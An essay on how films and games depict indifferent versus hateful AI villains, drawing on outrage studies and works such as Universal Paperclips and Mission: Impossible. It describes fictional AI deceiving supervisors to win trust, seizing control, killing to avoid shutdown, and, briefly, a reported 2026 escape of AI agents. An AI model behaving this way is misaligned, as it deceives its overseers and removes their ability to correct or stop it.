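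The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought people could resent indifference as well as malice. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he imagines that someone treads on his hand. It may hurt just as much if the person was trying to help him as if the person acted with contempt for his existence or a wish to injure him, but he would feel resentment only in the last two cases. Strawson thought people expect some goodwill from one another, so being treated as if they don't matter is itself an injury. The men in Stephen Crane's "The Open Boat" feel something like this when nature's indifference makes them want to throw bricks at the temple.

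Strawson also described cases where resentment fades. People don't usually resent a small child or someone who is seriously deranged, because they don't expect the same goodwill from them. They see someone to be managed or treated, and although they might have to fight that person, they can't really quarrel with them. An audience could take either view of the grid computer. Viewers who think it could have cared about the city may be furious that it didn't, while those who see it as faulty equipment will just want somebody to fix it.

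### Discrimination by an algorithm

In practice, people seem to fall somewhere between these two views. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based their experiments on a hiring program that Amazon developed and then scrapped because it marked women down. They also drew some inspiration from *Feet of Clay*, Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novel about golems. Participants read about a technology company that hires almost no women as software engineers because its screener gives women's applications lower ratings. Some read that the screener was a human specialist, and others that it was an algorithm.

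In the main comparison, which included 770 people, outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 when a human was responsible and 61.1 when an algorithm was. People also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced, at 59.4 against 74.7 for the human, and the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. The first 240 participants had not shown a clear difference, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. That would be a reason to doubt the result if it were the only one, but five further experiments, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, also found less outrage at algorithms.

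People still felt a good deal of outrage at the algorithm, and they rated it surprisingly high for prejudice. The prejudice rating combined answers to several statements, including that the screener "dislikes women". People leaned towards agreeing with these statements about a program that gives out stars, although the story never mentioned any feelings.

The makers' attitudes can also affect how people see the machine. In another experiment, outrage was 5.8 on a seven-point scale among people who read that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, about the same as the 5.9 among those who read about a prejudiced human. It was 5.0 when the firm was known for treating women well. A film could therefore make an indifferent machine seem hateful by giving it a hateful inventor.

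Making the machine itself more human had less effect on outrage. Bigman and colleagues told some people that the algorithm formed tastes and opinions as a human would, and told others that it was a mathematical tool. People thought the human-like algorithm was more prejudiced, at 59.8 against 46.4, but outrage was almost the same, at 51.8 and 52.1, although the researchers had expected the human-like algorithm to cause more. Their analysis suggests that its perceived prejudice did increase outrage, but that something else about it cancelled out the increase. A writer who gives a machine hateful opinions can't assume that they will make the audience angrier with it.

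Even the finding that people see algorithms as less prejudiced is in some doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite from four studies with 1,252 people, and Bigman worked on both projects. People's views may depend on how the story describes the algorithm, or on what they have recently heard about such programs.

### How to compare a hateful machine with an indifferent one

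None of these experiments compares a hateful AI character with an indifferent one, and most measure blame or outrage rather than fear. Fear can occur without either, as when someone is terrified of a shark but not angry with it.

Researchers could run a direct test with the story of the power cut by giving each reader one of four versions at random. The machine would kill four thousand people in every version, but the versions would differ in its motive and in whether it hunted the engineers trying to stop it.

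| Motive | Hunts the engineers | Ignores the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Blocks their roads to prolong the suffering | Picks the coldest night, then does nothing more |
| Indifferent | Blocks their roads to avoid a shutdown | Cuts the power to spare its transformers |

Readers would say how frightened they were and how likely they thought AI was to cause a real disaster, and the researchers would repeat the second question a week later. To measure interest, the researchers could offer each reader a small payment and see how much of it the reader would give up for the next chapter. They would also need to ask whether the machine hated anyone. Heider and Simmel's film suggests that many readers would say the indifferent machine that blocks the roads did.

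If malice holds an audience, hateful machines should do better than indifferent ones, whether or not they hunt anyone. If the hunt matters more, the two machines that hunt people should do better than the two that don't. Belief in the real danger may not follow the same pattern as fear, so the experiment could also test Kelsey Piper's view that hateful machines make people dismiss the risk.

By a common rule of thumb, each group in the study should have about 16/d² readers, where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. This gives a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In Bigman's British sample, the difference in outrage between the human and the algorithm was 0.26. At that size, the study would need about 237 readers for each of the four versions, or nearly 950 in all. If the true difference were only 0.2, it would need 1,600. The study should also use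 several stories by different writers, because readers might respond more strongly to a single hateful machine simply because its lines are better written.

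## How particular works have staged an uncaring machine

Audiences tend to assume that any machine that gets in people's way bears them a grudge, which is a problem for anyone writing an indifferent one. Since 2017, two video games, a television series and two film franchises have dealt with this problem in different ways.

### Universal Paperclips

Frank Lantz, a professor of game design at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips* as a free browser game in October 2017. The player takes the role of Bostrom's paperclip machine. The screen shows little except text, numbers and buttons. At first, the main button makes one paperclip from an inch of wire.

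The machine starts out running a small business. *2017*, an essay from the series *50 Years of Text Games*, reproduces an early screen on which the player has made 37 clips, sold eight at 25 cents each and earned two dollars. The player goes on to buy automatic clip-makers, advertise and trade shares. Growth depends on computing power, which human supervisors grant as they come to trust the machine, so the machine does good works to gain their trust. A cure for male baldness earns 20 points of trust and world peace earns 12. A review in Vice points out that these projects matter to the player only because they earn trust. Bostrom warned about this kind of cooperation, which lasts only as long as it benefits the machine.

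It stops paying once the player can spend 100 points of trust on releasing the HypnoDrones. These flying advertisements put the world under the machine's control, though according to Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, the game never reveals how. The fan-written site TV Tropes lists the game under "Easily Conquered World" because humanity doesn't resist.

At this point the game stops tracking people, without any message that anyone has died. The panel showing the company's money and the public's demand for clips disappears. "Unsold Inventory" becomes "Unused Clips", since there is nobody to sell to, and a new factory costs clips instead of dollars. The code sets a variable called humanFlag to zero. After that, adding processors uses up gifts from the machine's own swarm of drones instead of depending on human trust.

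The second stage uses up the Earth, which the game lists as about 6 octillion grams of available matter, roughly the planet's real mass. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms would weigh 400 trillion grams. On one screen in *2017*, the drones are collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second, a rate at which they would collect the mass of the entire human race in less than a tenth of a second. The program stores numbers to only about 16 significant digits, so subtracting the mass of ten million people from the Earth's in a single step would not change the stored figure.

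In the third stage, the machine sends self-copying probes into space. Some undergo "value drift", meaning they stop caring about paperclips, and these Drifters go to war with the rest. When the machine has beaten them and used up nearly everything, their leader, the Emperor of Drift, offers it exile in another universe, where the game starts again. A player who refuses has to take the machine apart for material, until only the original button and a little wire are left. The final total is 30 septendecillion paperclips, a three followed by 55 zeros. The program can't add one more clip to a number that large, so Lantz wrote code that changes the digits on the screen to make the last clicks appear to count.

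The tension comes from shortages of wire, money or power, then from the Drifters, and finally from the approaching end. Little of it comes from people, who are beaten without a fight. The Vice reviewer felt "fear and grief" while dismantling the machine. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, argues that games of this type lead players to think like a computer. He compares the opening with that of *Lemonade Stand*, an older business game that says "Hi!" and tells players they run a stall in a small town in California. Lantz's game opens with only a symbol like an old computer's command prompt and a short welcome, and nothing suggests that the player is a person. Schmalzer also thinks that player and computer remain separate in the end. The reviewer's grief supports him, because a real optimizer would have made the last clip as readily as the first.

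Some sentiment returns, but no malice. TV Tropes mentions that the player can build a monument to probes lost in the war and compose laments for them. Even these earn "honor", another currency, and there is no similar tribute to the human race.

This approach explains the optimizer's motive without a speech, because the player soon shares it. In Wired, Yudkowsky praised the game for making people understand what it is like to be something very far from human. The drawback is that nobody in the game has a story. Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work* describes such games as compelling only in a mechanical way. The novelist Charles Yu, quoted in *2017*, drew the bleaker conclusion from this game that humans would not be the protagonist of a machine takeover, and that it might not resemble a story at all.

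The film-maker Alberto Roldán faced this difficulty when he began adapting the game for film. He said the film "has to involve characters who feel like it's their story", and planned to centre it on the supervisors, portrayed as rich technologists who accept the machine's enormous gifts without asking questions.

### Horizon Zero Dawn

Guerrilla Games' *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) takes place about a thousand years after its machines destroyed life on Earth. Aloy, a young hunter from a tribe that knows almost nothing about the old world, finds an earpiece that plays old recordings and uses it to work out what happened as she explores the ruins.

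In the video game Horizon Zero Dawn, a company run by Ted Faro sells military robots in the 2060s that can build copies of themselves and, in an emergency, turn living matter into fuel. One swarm stops obeying orders. Nobody can switch it off because Faro made sure the robots had no back door, and it goes on fighting, multiplying and feeding. The swarm uses people as fuel, much as it uses grass. This is very close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The difference is that the swarm also kills people because they are shooting at it.

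In the recordings, the scientist Elisabet Sobeck calculates that everything will be dead in little more than a year. Commanders tell soldiers and civilians that her secret project, Zero Dawn, is a weapon that will save them if they hold out long enough. The project is a plan for after their deaths. An AI called GAIA will spend decades breaking the swarm's codes, shut the swarm down and then bring life back.

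Players listen to recordings of people planning for a victory that cannot come. The swarm needs hardly any scenes, because the conflict is between Sobeck and Faro, or among recruits who have just learned what they are working on. A human, Faro, also commits the cruellest personal act in the recordings when he kills the project's leading scientists and erases the archive of human knowledge they had prepared, supposedly to protect future people from it.

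The player can't fight a disaster that ended a thousand years ago, so the game adds a more conventional enemy, HADES. HADES is a part of GAIA built to wipe out a failed attempt at restoring life so that GAIA could try again. A mysterious signal frees it from GAIA's control, and it sets out to destroy a world that is doing well. It has a menacing voice and a cult of human followers, whose champion, Helis, is responsible for the death of the man who raised Aloy.

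HADES shows no sign of anger, yet it comes close to malice. Extinction was originally a way to clear the ground for another attempt, but after the signal, HADES pursues it for its own sake and risks its own existence to achieve it. That resembles hatred in Aristotle's sense. The story began with indifferent robots, but in the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), the signal turns out to come from Nemesis, a machine very like AM that hates the people who created it and left it locked away.

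### Mrs. Davis

Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof's series *Mrs. Davis* (2023) is a comedy about an app that almost everyone in the world consults and obeys. The app has no face. To speak to someone who doesn't use it, it has a nearby user listen through an earpiece and repeat its words, so the audience meets it through a series of friendly strangers.

Simone, a nun, refuses to use the app and blames it for her father's death. It asks her to find the Holy Grail, and she agrees on condition that it then switches itself off. The tension comes from the quest, her family and the question of why the app wants the Grail.

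A programmer named Joy originally designed the app for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American chicken-wing restaurant chain. Her code described complete customer satisfaction as a holy grail, and the app took the phrase literally. The virtual angel's wings it awards to helpful users also come from its origin as a Buffalo Wild Wings app.

The app's goal is to satisfy people, so it isn't strictly indifferent, but satisfaction only resembles welfare. Users who don't want to earn their wings the slow way can have them at once if they agree to die on a set "expiration date". Simone's former boyfriend, Wiley, has accepted one. The offer shows no ill will, and it is one of the few things in the series that are frightening as well as funny.

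The hatred in *Mrs. Davis* is Simone's hatred of the app. When she completes the quest, the app keeps its promise and shuts down, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have looked for a way out of the bargain. The ending makes sense if the app counts Simone as a customer, but it also gives her an unusually easy victory over such a powerful machine.

When a machine has a silly purpose, such as promoting a restaurant, it is hard to imagine it bearing a grudge against humanity, but it is also hard to keep it menacing. Hernandez and Lindelof mostly avoided this problem by writing a comedy. A thriller in which chicken wings end the world would have to overcome the audience's urge to laugh.

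### The last two Mission: Impossible films

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) opens aboard a Russian submarine. A program called the Entity makes the crew's instruments show an enemy that isn't there. The crew fire a torpedo at it, and the torpedo turns back and sinks them. The scene is frightening, though the machine appears only through false readings on a screen.

The film's director and co-writer, Christopher McQuarrie, then gave the Entity a human agent, Gabriel. Years before the story begins, Gabriel killed a woman whom the hero, Ethan Hunt, cared about. In Venice he kills another, Ilsa Faust, and he seems to enjoy what her death does to Hunt. The Entity needs Hunt out of the way because he is looking for the means to control or destroy it, but Gabriel's pleasure does nothing to further that plan.

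In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity has discarded Gabriel, who now wants to control it himself. It takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time while looking for a secure place to survive the nuclear war it wants to start. Its motive is underdeveloped, but it may want to kill everyone who could switch it off, as Skynet does.

The climax shows why a film-maker would want Gabriel. The star can chase him in a stunt and the audience can see him punished, neither of which is possible with a program. Hunt pursues him from one biplane to another in a long sequence that ends in Gabriel's death. Meanwhile, Hunt's colleague Grace has to trap the Entity on a storage device, and her main task is to pull out the device within a fraction of a second.

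Gabriel brings back the confrontation, revenge and punishment that a story loses without malice, but the hatred in these films has little to do with AI. Most of Gabriel's scenes would still work if the Entity were a stolen missile code. His presence may also lead viewers to think the Entity is sadistic because it employs a sadist, much as a firm's bad record affected how people saw the hiring algorithm.

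### M3GAN 2.0

*M3GAN 2.0* (2025) is the only one of these films to mention the paperclip example directly. Its villain is AMELIA, a military robot built from the stolen plans for M3GAN, the murderous doll of the first film. Wilson (2025), in *What Hollywood’s AI Horror Stories Tell Us About Safety vs. Security*, takes the reference seriously and reads the sequel as a story about an AI that follows its directives too well.

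AMELIA doesn't fit that description very well. According to a blog review, *Smart but Stunted* (2025), AMELIA's goal is to reach a "motherlode of AI knowledge" that would give it the power to destroy the world. A paperclip maximizer would also seek knowledge and power, but as a means to making paperclips, and the film gives AMELIA no comparable final purpose.

For much of the story, a campaigner for stricter AI regulation is controlling AMELIA to frighten the public. Looper's *M3GAN 2.0 Review* complains that AMELIA matters less than expected as the film adds more twist villains, and finds it less intimidating than the T-1000 of *Terminator 2*. BFI's *M3GAN 2.0* describes a conspiracy story about "another megalomaniac tech bro" as well as an apocalyptic AI.

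Wilson's description suits the original film better. An engineer tells M3GAN, a doll, to protect the engineer's orphaned niece from physical and emotional harm, and M3GAN starts killing whoever upsets the girl. The doll is following its goal too far, at least until it turns on the engineer and begins to sound spiteful.

Moving the conflict to the people around AMELIA gave the story secrets, betrayals and someone to unmask. It also removed the point of the paperclip example, because someone is now plotting the disaster.

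### "Recycled or ridiculous"

By late 2025, film journalists were tired of AI villains. No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?* reports a complaint in The Hollywood Reporter that these villains now seem either recycled or ridiculous. It cites *M3GAN 2.0*, *Tron: Ares* and the latest *Mission: Impossible*. Film-makers have been copying Hal's red eye since 1968, and the Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible*, is a "blue swirly graphic".

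The box-office evidence for this boredom is weak. mxdwn reports that *Tron: Ares* took $66 million worldwide in its first weekend, against a budget of $180 million. Some critics blamed audiences' fatigue with evil AI, while others blamed the film for being too positive about AI. The same failure can't easily support both explanations. mxdwn also observes that *Tron* was always a niche series whose earlier films disappointed too.

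The original *M3GAN*, a surprise hit about a killer AI, was a horror-comedy set mostly in one house. *M3GAN 2.0*, released less than three years later, is an action film. KQED lists wingsuits, neural implants, a vault heist and a 250-mph chase among the additions, and Looper criticizes the sequel for no longer trying to be scary. *Companion*, another 2025 film about a dangerous robot, scored 93% with critics on Rotten Tomatoes, according to Wilson. In that film too, the trouble starts with a person, who removes the robot's restrictions.

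No Film School advises screenwriters to give the machine a belief system and an emotion behind its evil, or to make it a metaphor for something like corporate greed, and it recommends AM as a model. This advice is reasonable for writers who want a memorable character, but it produces another hateful machine. A machine can also frighten people without a belief system. In Marketplace's *Why AI is Hollywood's favorite monster* (2024), the journalist Shira Ovide relays a professor's comparison of AI to horror villains such as Michael Myers and Hannibal Lecter, who are scary partly because nobody understands why they kill.

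An optimizer doesn't quite match that pattern either. It may have a clear motive, such as making paperclips, but knowing that motive doesn't help anyone reason with the machine.

The advice to think smaller is more useful. No Film School points out that Hal never tried to rule the universe and was at odds only with his crew and himself. It treats his behaviour as an emotional breakdown. In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) explains the same events without appealing to emotion. Hal is ordered to give the astronauts accurate information but also to hide the purpose of their mission, and an early screenplay makes this conflict explicit. As Hal tries to carry out both orders, the astronauts become obstacles. Rojas concludes that Hal doesn't need to hate anyone and is a more useful warning than Skynet.

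Both readings fit what happens on screen, which is probably one reason Hal works so well. He talks calmly, his orders are understandable, and viewers can decide for themselves whether he is frightened.

No Film School also argues that nobody can fear a program that helps with recipes and job applications. That was plausible before the break-ins of July 2026. That September, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, introduced an NPR discussion of killer AI in films by saying that such stories "feel more real than ever". Rojas's article, published in October, describes the escape of OpenAI's agents alongside the plot of *2001*.

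### Villains of 2026

The stories that critics discussed in 2026 had not obviously turned to indifferent machines. *Mercy*, a thriller released that January, has a premise that comes fairly close. An AI judge, played by Rebecca Ferguson, gives a detective 90 minutes to prove that he did not murder his wife. The judge has no personal stake in the result, but human judges aren't supposed to have one either. It can also be persuaded by evidence of innocence, so it gives weight to something that helps the innocent. The tension comes from the deadline and a human accusation. Slashdot's *Hollywood's AI Bet Isn't Paying Off*, a summary of a Wired article, quotes a reviewer who had already called it the worst film of the year.

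Other writers were more interested in the people who own the machines. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, describes many films about tech villains and thinks they could harm the tech industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. In the CBS series *Cupertino*, lawyers fight Silicon Valley companies in court. Maciak (2026), in *The Crusading Legal Drama With AI In Its Sights*, calls the series gripping and says it captures the public's deep wariness of AI.

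A courtroom suits this subject because lawyers can question an executive about what he knew, and he can lie, panic or confess without the program needing a personality. The executive doesn't need to be malicious either, and could be someone like Knobe's chairman, who cared only about profit.

Den of Geek's *The Electric State Confirms How Sci-FI Stories Use A.I. Characters Must Change* (2025) argues against the older alternative, the robot with a grievance. It objects to a film in which a robot demands "freedom from servitude" in a television debate, and argues that AI is now part of daily life and raises immediate moral questions, so writers can no longer treat it as a distant thought exercise. A robot worker can still represent a human one, as in *R.U.R.*, but audiences who use AI every day may now see the robot as a statement about AI.

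The safety researcher Stuart Armstrong told Empire in 2023 that "All AI movies get it really, really wrong." He added that humans make these films for other humans. That explains why the errors persist, since a film that portrayed machines accurately but bored people would not get made.

### Five ways to film a power cut

The grid computer that cuts power to a city to protect its transformers would be a difficult villain for a film because it has no face, no interest in the city and very little to do once the power is off. Each of the five devices solves some of these problems.

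| Device | The power cut told this way | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience in the machine's place | A player reduces wear on the transformers, and the city is a number marked "load" | Nobody has to explain the motive | The player may forget that there are victims |
| Effects only | Investigators play the last messages from a frozen block of flats | Mystery and grief | The danger may be over |
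| Human agent | A hired saboteur attacks the repair crews and enjoys it | A face, a fight and a punishment | The saboteur becomes the real villain |
| Absurd purpose | The machine is protecting a ten-year warranty | Nobody suspects a grudge | The audience may laugh at the wrong moment |
| People around the machine | The directors argue over whether to admit the fault | Characters who can lie or change their minds | The machine becomes incidental |

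The first two devices are the safest for a writer who wants to keep the machine indifferent, because neither requires it to talk to anyone. They are also hard to sustain for a whole film. Putting a player in the machine's place works in a game because the player has something to do every few seconds, but a cinema audience would be watching numbers change. Recordings work better on screen, but the film eventually has to put someone in the present in danger.

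The saboteur is the easiest addition to sell, but also the most likely to spoil the idea of an uncaring machine. He doesn't have to be cruel, though. He could be an engineer who takes the machine's money because his daughter is ill, and who has persuaded himself that the hospitals have plenty of fuel. He would still give the story a human opponent and a fight, and the audience would have less reason to imagine that the machine was a sadist.

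The warranty and the directors combine well. A scene in which the board discovers that four thousand people died for a warranty could be both funny and horrible, with the comedy coming from the people who approved the goal. The machine also stays dangerous if it is still running while they argue.

Viewers may not see a machine as indifferent. A writer can help them by showing it pass up a chance to be cruel when it has nothing to gain, as the Terminator does with the truck driver's companion. For example, a computer that has cut a city's power might trap an engineer in a tunnel on her way to the control room. When she smashes her transmitter, the only thing that made her a threat, the computer opens the gates. She may briefly think it has taken pity on her, but the city is still without power when she walks out.
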